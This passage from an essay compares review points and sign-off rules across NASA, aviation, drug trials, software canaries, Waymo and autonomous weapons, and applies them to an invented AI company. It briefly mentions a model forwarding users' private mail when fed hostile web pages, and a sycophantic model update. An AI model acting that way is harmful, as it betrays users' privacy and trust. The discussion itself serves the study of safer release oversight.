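Putting the specialists and the decider in one room would remove the levels, but groups lose information too. Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student president. When every member read everything, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member saw only some of that candidate's good points, although the group together had all the facts. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile, because people can find the right answer only by combining what they know.

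Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact only one person knows comes up 30% of the time, but a fact all four know comes up 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76% of the time. People also tend to trust facts that fit what they already prefer, so a group may ignore a fact only one member knew, even after hearing it.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. But the experimenters designed the puzzles so that the shared facts would mislead, and nobody knows how many real meetings are like that. The volunteers also had little at stake and usually no boss in the room. The Challenger engineers did get their facts into the discussion, but lost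 the argument over what those facts meant.

Disagreement helps groups find the best answer when the information pointing to it is split among their members. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a task of this kind, called a hidden profile. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever solved it. Groups that started out divided did better, even when every member's initial preference was wrong, because they discussed the case more thoroughly.

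An organisation may not get this benefit by appointing somebody to disagree. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared appointed devil's advocates with people who really held the minority view. The real dissenters prompted others to think of more original solutions. In related work, an appointed advocate led people to come up with further arguments for what they already believed. These studies used small laboratory groups and mostly measured what people thought of, not whether they decided better. An appointed critic may still be better than none. Schwenk (1990) combined earlier experiments and found that devil's advocacy produced better decisions than following an expert's recommendation. Ball's case was unusual because he meant what he said but his colleagues treated it as a role.

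A leader can also draw out objections by asking for them. *Tell It Like It Is* (Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment by Maier and Solem (1952) in which only one member of each group had the right answer. When the leader encouraged everyone to give an opinion, 76% of the groups got it right, compared with 36% when the leader was inactive. Reinartz did ask for comments at the end of the Challenger call, but by then Thiokol's managers had already announced the company's position, so an engineer who spoke up would have been contradicting his employer in front of its customer.

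### Groupthink and its critics

Many accounts of Challenger blame groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis made famous in 1972. He argued that members of a close-knit group value agreement so highly that they suppress their doubts, ignore warnings and stop considering alternatives. His main examples were American foreign policy disasters, such as the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. His remedies include having the leader withhold an opinion at first and holding another discussion after everybody seems to agree.

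Aldag and Fuller (1993) objected that most of the evidence for groupthink came from case studies of fiascos. A researcher who already knows that a decision failed will readily find signs of bad discussion, and may never look for the same signs behind successes. Experiments had supported only parts of the theory. Kramer (1998) went back to Janis's cases with newer documents and argued that Kennedy and Johnson thought more about their political position than about harmony among their advisers.

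Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had outside analysts, who did not know what the study was testing, read accounts of Janis's cases and rate how each group had worked. Good advisory processes were associated with good outcomes, and a leader's willingness to accept dissent was among the clearest differences. But group closeness, which was central to Janis's theory, did not predict which groups had trouble. The accounts were written by people who knew the outcomes, which may have influenced the ratings.

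Boisjoly and Thompson lost the argument on the Challenger call because the customer was displeased and four managers had the authority to overrule them. Groupthink is also a poor description of this case, since the two men did not suppress their doubts or come round to the majority, and the people they were arguing with belonged to another organisation 1,500 miles away.

Kelman and his team interviewed the heads of 20 US federal agencies or large offices in 2012 and 2013 to learn how leaders take advice in ordinary times. Experts had nominated ten of them as outstanding, and the researchers drew the other ten at random, replacing four who declined. The two groups worked in much the same way. Thirteen of the 20 mentioned their efforts to hear different opinions without being asked, and one sometimes held secret ballots. All ten outstanding executives could give an example of changing their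 minds. They differed from the others mainly in valuing decisiveness more, so Kelman and his team suggest that endless analysis may be at least as great a danger in government as groupthink.

The interviews cannot really support that comparison, because leaders can describe the objections they heard but cannot count the ones that somebody below them dropped. One executive was pleased after a meeting that nobody had opposed a point, then learned from a colleague that "around here, if people disagree with you, they don't say anything".

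Kelman, Sanders and colleagues' *I Won't Back Down*, another paper from the same interviews, reports that when asked about their hardest decision, most of the executives, including all ten outstanding ones, described one that had needed courage more than information. The researchers conclude that further advice may sometimes only weaken a leader's resolve. A leader who is sure of being courageous can still be wrong. But Lund had written the recommendation himself, and during the caucus in Utah he had enough information and needed the nerve to stand by it.

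### Starliner and NASA's reforms

After Columbia, NASA gave senior engineers and safety officials, whom it calls Technical Authorities, a line of command separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. This reform was tested after Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June 2024. Five of the capsule's thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time the crew could not fully control it. They recovered four of the thrusters and docked, and NASA then had to decide whether they should return in the same capsule.

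NASA released an independent team's report on the flight in February 2026, and much of it resembles Boisjoly's experience. *We failed them*, in The Space Review, reports that the team interviewed 66 people, some of whom felt they had to show that the capsule was unsafe when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One said that opposing the programme's leaders was like "pushing a rock uphill". *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes the investigators' finding that the leaders seemed to have taken a position before hearing everyone, and that others went quiet as a result. An interviewee recalled people asking, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants."

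Warnings about Starliner's thrusters began to be discounted years before the crew launched. Thrusters had failed on both uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said that investigators of those flights often stopped before finding the cause, or accepted the problem as an unexplained anomaly. NASA then agreed to fly a crew without establishing whether the thrusters could withstand the heat, a decision the report criticises for "effectively mischaracterizing the severity" of the risk.

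This time the objectors won, and NASA sent Starliner back empty in September 2024. The astronauts returned the following March in a SpaceX capsule. The Technical Authorities and the managers of the space station felt that the programme was ignoring them, and according to the report, "governance intervention" was needed to get more data analysed before the final decision. So the separate line of command may well have mattered, even though it did not make people feel free to speak. NASA also had an easier choice than in 2003, because the astronauts could wait on the station until another company's spacecraft fetched them. The investigators heard that some Starliner managers, who had worked on the shuttle, may have been slow to see this because the shuttle usually had no such alternative.

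Bringing the crew home in Starliner might not have been a mistake, since the capsule landed safely without them. But another thruster failed during the descent, leaving no backup in one direction of control. If the last one had failed, a crew on board would have died. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the investigators judged the mission "ultimately successful in preserving crew safety" but called its leadership "overly risk-tolerant".

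Their account of the meetings relies on people's memories of a bitter argument, and Isaacman was criticising his predecessors' decisions. But Boeing did not dispute the findings, and SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has made cultural changes in line with them.

Starliner's managers published no agenda for their meetings, so people attended all of them in case the managers used one to decide how the crew would return. NASA's outside safety panel thought the agency should have declared a mishap or a close call soon after Starliner docked. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said this would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide.

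## Review points: what makes them able to stop a release

A review point is a set point at which someone must examine the evidence before work may move to the next stage. Several organisations in the earlier cases had one, including NASA, which held reviews before shuttle flights, and Microsoft and OpenAI, which had a joint safety board. Whether a review can stop anything depends largely on details that people settle, or forget to settle, before the meeting.

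The invented company's trial grew from 500 testers to 40,000 users. Its first approval would have worked better if it had limited the trial to 500 people, using the model only in chat, for 28 days, and had said that adding users, tools or a new model version would end the approval early. It would also have helped to say that the trial would stop when the approval ended, until somebody renewed the approval. These terms cover the approval's scope, when it expires, which changes reopen it and what happens if nobody decides. Under them, the account manager who let the testing firms invite colleagues in week two would have had to ask first.

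The company also has to choose when to hold the review. Stopping a release is most disruptive in the last week before launch, but months earlier there may be no finished model to test. The company can meet twice, first to set the criteria and later to apply them. Setting the criteria first matters because people who have already seen a result tend to argue about the standard. If the testers and the product team agree in March that the model may forward private mail in at most one of 400 trials with hostile web pages, three failures in 40 trials in May are enough to decide against release. Without that agreement, they'll have to decide at the May meeting whether three failures in 40 is too many.

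Reviewers also need someone to supply the evidence. The team that built the model knows best where it might fail, but it also loses the most if the launch is delayed. A company can use the team's knowledge and still have people outside the team choose some of the tests and report the results directly to the reviewers.

### If nobody decides

Suppose reviewers examine 80% of steps before the planned date, and catch a serious fault in 70% of the faulty steps they examine. They are then late for 20% of faulty steps and miss the fault in another 24% (0.8 × 0.3). If steps proceed by default, all 44% go ahead on the planned date. If steps stop by default, only the 24% go ahead on that date, and the other 20% wait.

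When the reviewers reach the waiting steps, they will miss 30% of those faults as well, which is another 6% of the total. A default to stop therefore lets 30% of faulty steps through, so it prevents 14 in every 100 rather than the 20 in the first comparison.

Waiting for review also delays sound steps. If late reviews arrive ten days late on average, the average delay over all steps is two days. Suppose one step in 20 is faulty. Out of 100 steps that the reviewers have not reached in time, five are faulty, and waiting lets the reviewers catch 3.5 of them but delays all 100. Waiting is worthwhile if a faulty step does more than about 29 times as much harm as a delay. That is probably true of access to users' private mail, but probably not of a change of colour scheme.

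The default will also affect how people behave. When a step must wait for approval, the team that wants it has a reason to chase the reviewers, whereas under a default to proceed, the team benefits if the reviewers stay busy. But chasing can make reviewers careless. If they responded on time in 95% of cases but caught only half the faults, about 48% of faulty steps would be approved on time, which is worse than a default to proceed with slower, more careful reviewers.

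### Why pilots land when the rule says not to

Airline crews reach a review point on every landing approach. By a set height, typically 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather, the aircraft should have the right speed, path, rate of descent, and wing and wheel settings. If it doesn't, the approach is called unstable, and most airlines require the pilots to go around, meaning climb away and try again. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) states that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews go around in only about 3% of those. Accidents are rare enough that nearly all the crews who continue land safely and learn that continuing works.

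The foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reported a survey of 2,340 pilots around the world. If a pilot had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years, the researchers randomly chose which kind of event the pilot should recall. Pilots recalling a go-around gave an average rating of 4.2 on a six-point scale of how risky and unmanageable the approach had seemed, compared with 2.4 for those recalling a landing. Fewer than half of the pilots who landed had discussed going around, and 13% remembered anybody in the cockpit urging it, compared with 56% of the pilots who had gone around.

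Pilots who landed were also less likely to consider their airline's criteria realistic, and fewer than half expected a reprimand. Both groups rated company pressure as a very small influence. Many of the pilots who landed regretted it afterwards. On a six-point scale, pilots who landed gave an average rating of 4.2 to the statement that they should not have decided as they did, compared with 1.4 for pilots who had gone around.

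These reports are volunteers' memories, and the approaches that ended in landings were less dangerous than those that ended in go-arounds. Pilots who landed reported wind shear in 13% of cases and a wet or otherwise contaminated runway in 6%, against 20% and 12% for those who went around. Some pilots who landed may therefore have been right to judge the risk as lower. Crews also reported that about one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits.

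The written rule makes stopping the default, but the aircraft is already descending and the pilots can land by continuing what they are doing. A go-around requires one of them to speak up and both to carry out a manoeuvre they rarely perform. Launch preparations can similarly make release the default in practice at a company whose written default is to stop.

Managers didn't know how badly the rule was working. Of 128 airline managers in a separate survey, only 34 would estimate how often crews across the industry obeyed it, and their average guess was 20%. Managers who estimated compliance at their own airlines gave an average of 34%. A couple of airlines told the project that their crews complied nearly 100% of the time. If those unverified figures are right, the low compliance at other airlines is avoidable.

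Under many procedures, the monitoring pilot speaks only if something is wrong, so silence can mean that the approach is stable, that the pilot has not noticed a problem, or that the pilot is afraid of the captain. As a remedy, Blajev and Curtis prefer calls that pilots must make every time, so that silence is itself a warning. A release meeting can work the same way if each reviewer has to say "go", instead of the chair asking whether anyone objects. At the end of the Challenger teleconference, Reinartz asked for comments and took silence as agreement.

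The project also recommended criteria that pilots could believe in. A rule might require crews to go around unless they touch down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. On a long, dry runway with a headwind, pilots will see little point in that. The airline could let them extend the limit to ten seconds if the whole crew agrees before the descent and the runway is longer than needed by a set margin. Pilots can then still use their judgment, but they have to do so before they are tired and close to landing.

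A stable approach at 500 feet does not guarantee a safe landing. Over 16 years, just over half of the landings in which an aircraft ran off the runway had followed a fully stable approach and gone wrong only at the end. Premium on Safety (2020) reports that the foundation proposed another check at 300 feet, and that crews are typically trained that either pilot can call a go-around until the engines' reverse thrust is deployed. A pilot who objects therefore doesn't have to persuade the captain first.

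### Doses, waiting times and monitoring boards

In the first human trials of a drug, researchers start with a small dose and decide after each group of volunteers whether the next group may have more. Cancer researchers have long used a simple rule. Three patients receive a dose. If none has a serious toxic reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If exactly one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if none of those three has a serious reaction. In every other case, they stop raising the dose.

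Nobody has to argue about what counts as a bad result, and the rule's protection can be calculated. If a dose seriously harms a proportion *p* of patients, the chance that researchers will raise the dose is (1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵. That is about 91% for a dose that harms 10% of patients, and still 17% for one that harms half of them, because six patients are too few to expose every bad dose. The rule keeps the number of people harmed small while researchers find out whether a dose is safe.

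A 2006 trial in London exposed too many people between one decision and the next. Six healthy volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. The dose was 500 times smaller than the one found safe in animals, according to Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, but all six suffered life-threatening organ failure after the first infusion. All survived. The staff had dosed them simultaneously, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, so a careful decision before the second group could not have helped them.

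The researchers had proper approval, and *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* reports that they had followed the methods of the time. An official expert group made 22 recommendations, and the European Medicines Agency issued a guideline in 2007. *Beyond Body Weight* describes two changes that bear directly on staged release. For high-risk drugs, researchers now start from the smallest dose expected to have any biological effect, instead of working down from what animals tolerated. They also use sentinel dosing, in which one volunteer receives the drug while the others wait. Because the reaction to TGN1412 came on fast, even a short wait would probably have spared five of the six volunteers.

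A waiting period protects people only from harm that appears before it ends. In 2016, a volunteer in Rennes, France, died in a trial of a drug called BIA 10-2474, which many others had already taken at lower doses. French government inspectors later criticised the trial's staff for giving the rest of his group their next dose on schedule, the morning after he went to hospital, without first finding out how he was. *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* reports that the European agency revised its guideline after the death and that the new version took effect in February 2018.

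Larger clinical trials often have a data monitoring board, a group of independent doctors and statisticians who look at the results while the trial is running. They can see which treatment is doing better, while the trial's own doctors usually can't. Boards use stopping boundaries, which are results set in advance that would justify ending the trial early. The boundaries have to be strict because checking repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a board checks a useless drug five times and stops whenever the result reaches the usual 5% level of statistical significance, it will wrongly declare a difference about 14% of the time. One common boundary therefore requires, at each early look, a result that chance alone would produce less than once in 1,000 times.

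An AI developer can make this mistake in the other direction. Suppose a faulty model has a 30% chance of passing a safety test, and its team makes trivial adjustments and runs the test again each time it fails. After five attempts, the chance that it has passed at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A criterion fixed beforehand should therefore specify how many attempts count as well as the passing score. Monitoring boards still use judgment, since a boundary cannot cover every kind of harm, but everyone can see when a board departs from it.

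### Gates that hardly ever close

Many manufacturers develop new products in stages, with a review before each. *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System*, by Cooper, the management scholar who developed the system, describes these reviews, or gates, as "Go/Kill" decision points where managers either fund the next stage or end the project. In practice, managers seldom end one. Cooper has long complained about this and blames development programmes that have too many projects for too few people. Gupta, Smits and Weig (2017), writing for the consultancy McKinsey, likewise found that companies rarely delay or halt funding at a traditional gate. Because participants expect the funding to continue, they have little reason to prepare for a real decision, and the people who could make one often don't attend.

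Consultants sell remedies for weak gates, so they have an interest in finding that gates are weak. A low refusal rate is also ambiguous. Teams may abandon their worst projects before the meeting because they expect hard questions, in which case the gate is working even if it never refuses a project.

A company can still learn something by counting its refusals. If one proposal in ten is faulty and reviewers catch 70% of those, they should refuse about 7% of proposals. Thirty approvals in a row would then happen by chance about 11% of the time, and 60 in a row about 1%. After 60, either the proposals are unusually good or the reviewers aren't really reviewing, and the company could find out which by submitting a proposal with a known fault.

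In *Optimizing the Stage-Gate Process*, Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt report that the best companies build tougher gates, score projects against one another and involve senior managers. The researchers started from successful companies, so their findings do not prove that tough gates caused the success. Ranking projects is still useful, because a manager who wants to continue with one must say which other project should lose its staff. A safety review has no such built-in reason to refuse, because two models can both be safe to release or both be unsafe.

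### Software that advances unless an alarm sounds

Large internet companies change their software so often that proceeding by default has become accepted practice. Engineers send a new version to a small share of users, called a canary, and compare it with the old one. If nothing looks wrong, the system automatically extends the new version to more users. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which a faulty version fails on 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail before the system pauses the release, reverses it or calls an engineer.

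People can be almost absent from this process. In an article that AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud computing business, sent to a US standards agency, the engineer Clare Liguori explains that a colleague must approve each code change, and that this is normally the last human approval before customers receive it. Nobody watches most releases. In effect, engineers make the go or no-go decision beforehand, when they design the alarms. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* recommends reversing a release automatically when a condition they have defined occurs.

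This suits faults that appear within minutes, that a computer can count and that engineers can undo. Even then, Google's engineers warn that operators may disable or ignore a check that keeps raising false alarms. The comparison also has a moving baseline, like the approvals in the invented company. Google's tool checks whether the canary is "meaningfully worse", as Communications of the ACM puts it, not whether the service is healthy in absolute terms. If each of 100 updates made a service take 1% longer to respond, and nobody counted that as meaningful, it would end up taking 2.7 times as long.

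There is little independent evidence on how much harm the method prevents. Chamley, a Google engineer, cites an estimate by Waze, Google's navigation app, that such trials can prevent a quarter of its incidents. That would be a worthwhile reduction, but the estimate is for a navigation service, where a bad version usually shows up as errors or delays.

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 would not have triggered an alarm based on users' ratings. An error counter would also miss a model helping someone plan a crime, since the answer would arrive promptly and satisfy the user. For faults like these, proceeding by default means assuming that whatever nobody measures is fine.

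### How Waymo approves a new version of its driver

Waymo runs taxis without human drivers in several American cities, and its published rules are the closest detailed example of a review point for an AI system. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that the company applies before releasing a new version of its driving software. Some concern performance, such as predicted collisions per million miles compared with those of human drivers, or behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. Others concern the engineering process, such as whether engineers have finished the planned safety analyses and resolved known problems on time.

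The company sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation. A named owner for each criterion proposes a target and later reports the results. A steering committee of senior leaders turns the proposals into guidance, and after the tests it drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves both the targets and the release, so its members have committed to a standard before they judge the results. A separate team questions the methods, which gives the board some protection against owners who are too attached to their own measurements.

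Besides approving or rejecting a release, the board decides in what conditions the cars may drive, how quickly the new version spreads through the fleet, how many miles the cars may cover and how those miles are divided among cities. Suppose Waymo predicted one injury per million miles and feared that the true rate might be three times as high. With a limit of two million miles, it would expect two injuries at the predicted rate and six at the higher one. Without the limit, nobody could estimate how many injuries the higher rate would cause.

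The approval covers one configuration of hardware and software on a particular vehicle for a particular use. A new set of sensors or a new car model may lead to extra reviews. Outside regulators also tie permission to a defined scope. Waymo's filing with California's utilities regulator attaches a map of where the state's motor vehicle department had approved the company to operate, as amended on 21 November 2025. Few software companies have a limit as clear and easy to check as a boundary on a map.

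After a release, Waymo's staff monitor whether the cars perform as predicted. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes this as a test of the measurements used to approve the release. Staff can suspend all or part of the service, and Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has blocked a whole deployment or restricted one already under way. If so, Waymo's reviews have stopped or restricted releases in practice, though Favarò and colleagues do not say which ones.

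This is Waymo's own account, and it leaves out the targets, so outsiders can't tell whether they are demanding. Waymo does not combine the twelve results into a score. No criterion has automatic priority, and the board has to weigh them together, so its members could persuade themselves to approve a release despite the targets. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how companies should show that they are ready.

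A developer of general-purpose AI would find parts of this hard to copy. Waymo can compare its collisions with those of human drivers, but nobody knows how often people normally get dangerous advice from a library. Deliberate misuse is also less of a problem for Waymo, since few passengers try to use its cars as weapons. Even without solving these problems, a developer could set its targets early, name a board that must approve each release, and limit each approval to certain users and tools. Who should sign is a separate question, as is what AI developers actually do, including how they use thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

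### Delay and splitting

Review points slow down useful work, and sometimes the delay does harm, for instance when a new version fixes a security flaw that criminals are already using. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists emergency workarounds that skip steps as a common bad practice, but people will invent a workaround if there is no official one. A company could let one named person approve an urgent change for 72 hours, after which the change lapses unless the full review has approved it. Withdrawing a model should need no review, though staff should practise it beforehand.

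Much of the remaining delay comes from reviewing every change with equal care. In the invented company, the stricter wording would have sent all five changes back for approval. A reviewer could have decided whether to allow the extra testers in an hour by checking the firms' agreements and the tests. Access to mail needed weeks of new testing, which is the kind of delay a review is meant to cause.

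People may also respond to a threshold by staying just below it. If adding more than 10,000 users requires a full review, a team can add 36,000 in four steps of 9,000 without one. The bank lenders whom McNamara and colleagues studied similarly avoided closer monitoring by not downgrading risky borrowers. Some splitting is innocent, and even good practice. Google recommends small releases because they are easier to undo and make it easier to see which change caused a fault. Combining changes into one large release to simplify the review would lose these benefits.

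The company can keep the small releases and count their users together. If the limit of 10,000 applies to all users added since the last full review, the second group of 9,000 triggers another review. The count still wouldn't reflect the danger that web browsing and mail access created together, so the company also needs a list of powers that reopen the approval regardless of the number of users. The list should apply whether an engineer adds a power by writing new code or by changing a setting. Amazon already puts changes to settings through the same kind of automated checks as changes to code, because a bad setting can do as much damage.

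A determined team can get around these rules too, perhaps by describing a new tool as an improvement to an old one. Reviewers can catch some of this by comparing the system now in use with the one they last approved in full, instead of relying on the team's list of changes. That takes longer than reading a form, so they may have to do it for only a random sample of releases.

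## Sign-off rules: who must say yes, and what a signature changes

A sign-off is a named person's formal approval of a step. Companies often collect several before a release without deciding what effect each one has. A person's objection can block the release if their signature is required, but not if they were only asked for an opinion.

The tester whose model forwarded a user's private mail in three of 40 trials could have one of three roles in the decision. If she only advises, the person in charge can read her warning and launch anyway, without answering her. If the step needs her consent, the model gets no access to mail until she says yes. If she has a veto, she can stop the step by saying no, but it goes ahead if she says nothing. Consent and veto look much the same on an organisation chart, but when she is ill or has 30 other forms to read, only a step that needs her consent will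 wait for her.

Whoever has final authority makes the decision and answers for it, including for any harm caused by waiting. The tester probably shouldn't have that authority. She knows about the mail problem, but somebody has to weigh it against the harm of a delay. Giving everyone a veto isn't a solution either, because three people who each independently block one in ten sound releases will together block about 27% of them.

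Titles don't reliably show who holds which power. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises, as its name suggests, but before the Challenger launch a NASA manager would not overrule a contractor's recommendation even though it appalled him. Refusing to sign also achieves little if someone else can sign instead, as Allan McDonald said happened when he refused that night.

### Two votes against launching Discovery

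In July 2005, on the first shuttle flight after the loss of Columbia, a large piece of foam again broke off the fuel tank, but it missed the shuttle. NASA removed the foam from that part of the tank. For the next flight, STS-121, engineers worried most about 37 smaller pieces of foam called ice-frost ramps, each weighing about a pound and a half (Kestenbaum, 2006).

Engineers had tested a new ramp shape in a wind tunnel, but a large chunk blew off, while the old shape lost very little. According to Spaceflight Now, they thought the old ramps would shed no piece heavier than 0.2 pounds but could not prove it. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, and other senior managers shipped the tank to Florida with the old ramps, against the wishes of Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer. After a review on 31 May 2006, Wayne Hale, who managed the shuttle programme,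 agreed to list the danger as "probable/catastrophic". He still thought NASA could justify a few flights while engineers worked on a better ramp.

The formal decision came at a flight readiness review on 17 June, which hundreds of people attended. At the end, about 20 senior officials voted go or no-go, and only O'Connor and Scolese voted no-go. The vote understated the opposition, because specialists at lower levels agreed with them. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres, which called the risk unacceptable and wrote that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program".

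Griffin approved the launch and publicly explained why. In *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*, he says he did not expect to lose a crew, because a foam strike would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit. The astronauts could then try a repair, or wait at the space station until another shuttle came for them. He also had a deadline, because the Bush administration wanted NASA to finish the station and retire the shuttle by 2010. Griffin said finishing the station would mean taking "some programmatic risks", as Spaceflight Now reported.

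O'Connor and Scolese declined to concur when they signed the Certificate of Flight Readiness, NASA's official approval. But they added handwritten notes that they did not oppose Griffin's decision, because the crew could take refuge in the station (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). Two days after the review, they explained in *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006) that they still thought NASA should redesign the ramps before flying. O'Connor was not entirely comfortable with the refuge plan. In *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts*, he says that nine people on the station would be "a real stress" and that the astronauts would not be home yet. But he felt that managers had heard him, and he was not going to "lie down in the flame trench", the channel under the launch pad that carries away the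 exhaust.

Discovery launched on 4 July, after delays for bad weather, and its crew came home safely.

If NASA had lost the shuttle, Griffin could not have said, as senior managers did after Challenger, that he had never heard the objections. He had to give his reasons before the launch, while people could still dispute them. According to review slides from NASA (2006), engineers had accepted the ramp debris for only two flights, so someone would have to raise the question again before a third.

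The record did not make the ramps any safer, and neither it nor the safe landing settled who was right. As in Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, a safe outcome did not show that the risk was low. O'Connor and Scolese had also written that they did not oppose the launch, so their no-go votes served as advice, and it is unknown whether Griffin would have launched against their full opposition. The case for flying also depended on a rescue by a second shuttle, which NASA had never attempted.

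### Objections that need a written answer

British ministers who overrule their officials on spending must do so in writing. The most senior official in each department is its accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for how the department uses public money. Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, this official checks whether a proposal is lawful, proper, good value and feasible. If it fails any of these tests, the official tells the minister, who may change it or drop it. The official cannot veto the proposal, but it can go ahead over the objection only if the minister gives the official a formal written direction, and the minister then bears the responsibility.

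The government has normally published these letters since 2011, according to its collection *Ministerial Directions*. If a letter has to stay confidential, the official sends it to the chairs of two parliamentary committees and tells them why and when the need for secrecy should end, according to a Treasury answer carried by Parallel Parliament.

In an older case, from 1991, Tim Lankester, the head of Britain's overseas aid ministry, objected to spending £234 million on a dam at Pergau in Malaysia, which he considered a bad use of aid. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, directed him in writing to pay. Parliament's auditors reported on the affair in 1993, and the next year the High Court ruled the aid unlawful. Lankester's objection did not stop the dam, but because the direction was in writing, the auditors could see who had objected, on what grounds, and who had overruled him.

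A decision that needed a direction may still be a good one. In 2020, officials asked for directions on emergency pandemic schemes because nobody could show in time that the schemes were good value, and ministers could reasonably decide not to wait. The rule covers only spending, and an official who wants to stay on good terms with a minister may be reluctant to ask for a letter that Parliament will read.

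An American president must sign a document called a finding to authorise a covert action, a secret operation abroad in which the government hides its own part. The present rules grew out of the Iran-Contra affair. In November 1985, the CIA helped ship missiles to Iran without a finding. President Ronald Reagan signed one in December to approve what had already happened, and his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed it. In 1987, Reagan banned retroactive findings and required written ones, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Congress put similar rules into law in 1991.

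The statute requires the president to determine that a covert operation is necessary for identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security (govinfo, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*). In an emergency, the president can decide before the finding is written, but must record the decision at the time and produce the written finding within 48 hours (Brookings, 2020). The finding must also name the agencies taking part. The president generally reports it to Congress's intelligence committees before the operation starts (Congressional Research Service, 2019), but the committees cannot veto it.

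This rule would catch an approval form that an executive signs only on launch morning. It is less effective at keeping an approval within its original scope. On 17 September 2001, President George W. Bush signed a secret authorisation for the CIA to capture and detain suspected terrorists. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2014 that the authorisation did not mention interrogation, but the CIA went on to use waterboarding and other coercive methods on its prisoners.

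### Two approvals for an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense requires two senior reviews of weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. Under its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three must approve it again before the armed forces put it into use, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. If any of the three does not act, the weapon cannot move to the next stage.

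At the first review, the officials look mainly at the design and the plans. They check, for instance, whether the weapon will break off an attack or ask an operator for input if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. At the second, they check whether tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, confirm that the weapon works as planned. A refusal at the first review comes before the department has paid for most of the work.

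A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed enough to put it outside the earlier approval. Officials therefore have to compare it with the version they approved, not just with the previous version. The five employees in the invented company had no such rule.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including supervised systems that shoot at equipment to defend bases or crewed ships against incoming attacks. The 2023 version added an exemption for similar systems that protect uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this would make it easier to arm a robot dog. But the directive calls for acquisition rules that require someone to document that an exemption applies, before development and again before use. Such a document might have settled the argument over whether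 GPT-4 Turbo could skip OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a loophole. The group also cites a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Perhaps no weapon had reached that level of autonomy, or developers had designed theirs to stay within the exemptions. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons they were reviewing, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore do not know whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon.

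The rules may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that President Donald Trump ordered the department in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days. The order was partly meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian summary of *Washington Post* reporting.

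That month Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, signed a memo on defences against drones. Anyone who rejects a request to use such a system must sign an explanation, and if an official has not answered within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's office, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Soldiers under attack from drones have good reason to want this, because delay can kill them. But a reviewer with a vague worry, like Boisjoly's about the cold, will find it harder to refuse when only a refusal needs a signed explanation.

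### Answering for the decision or for the result

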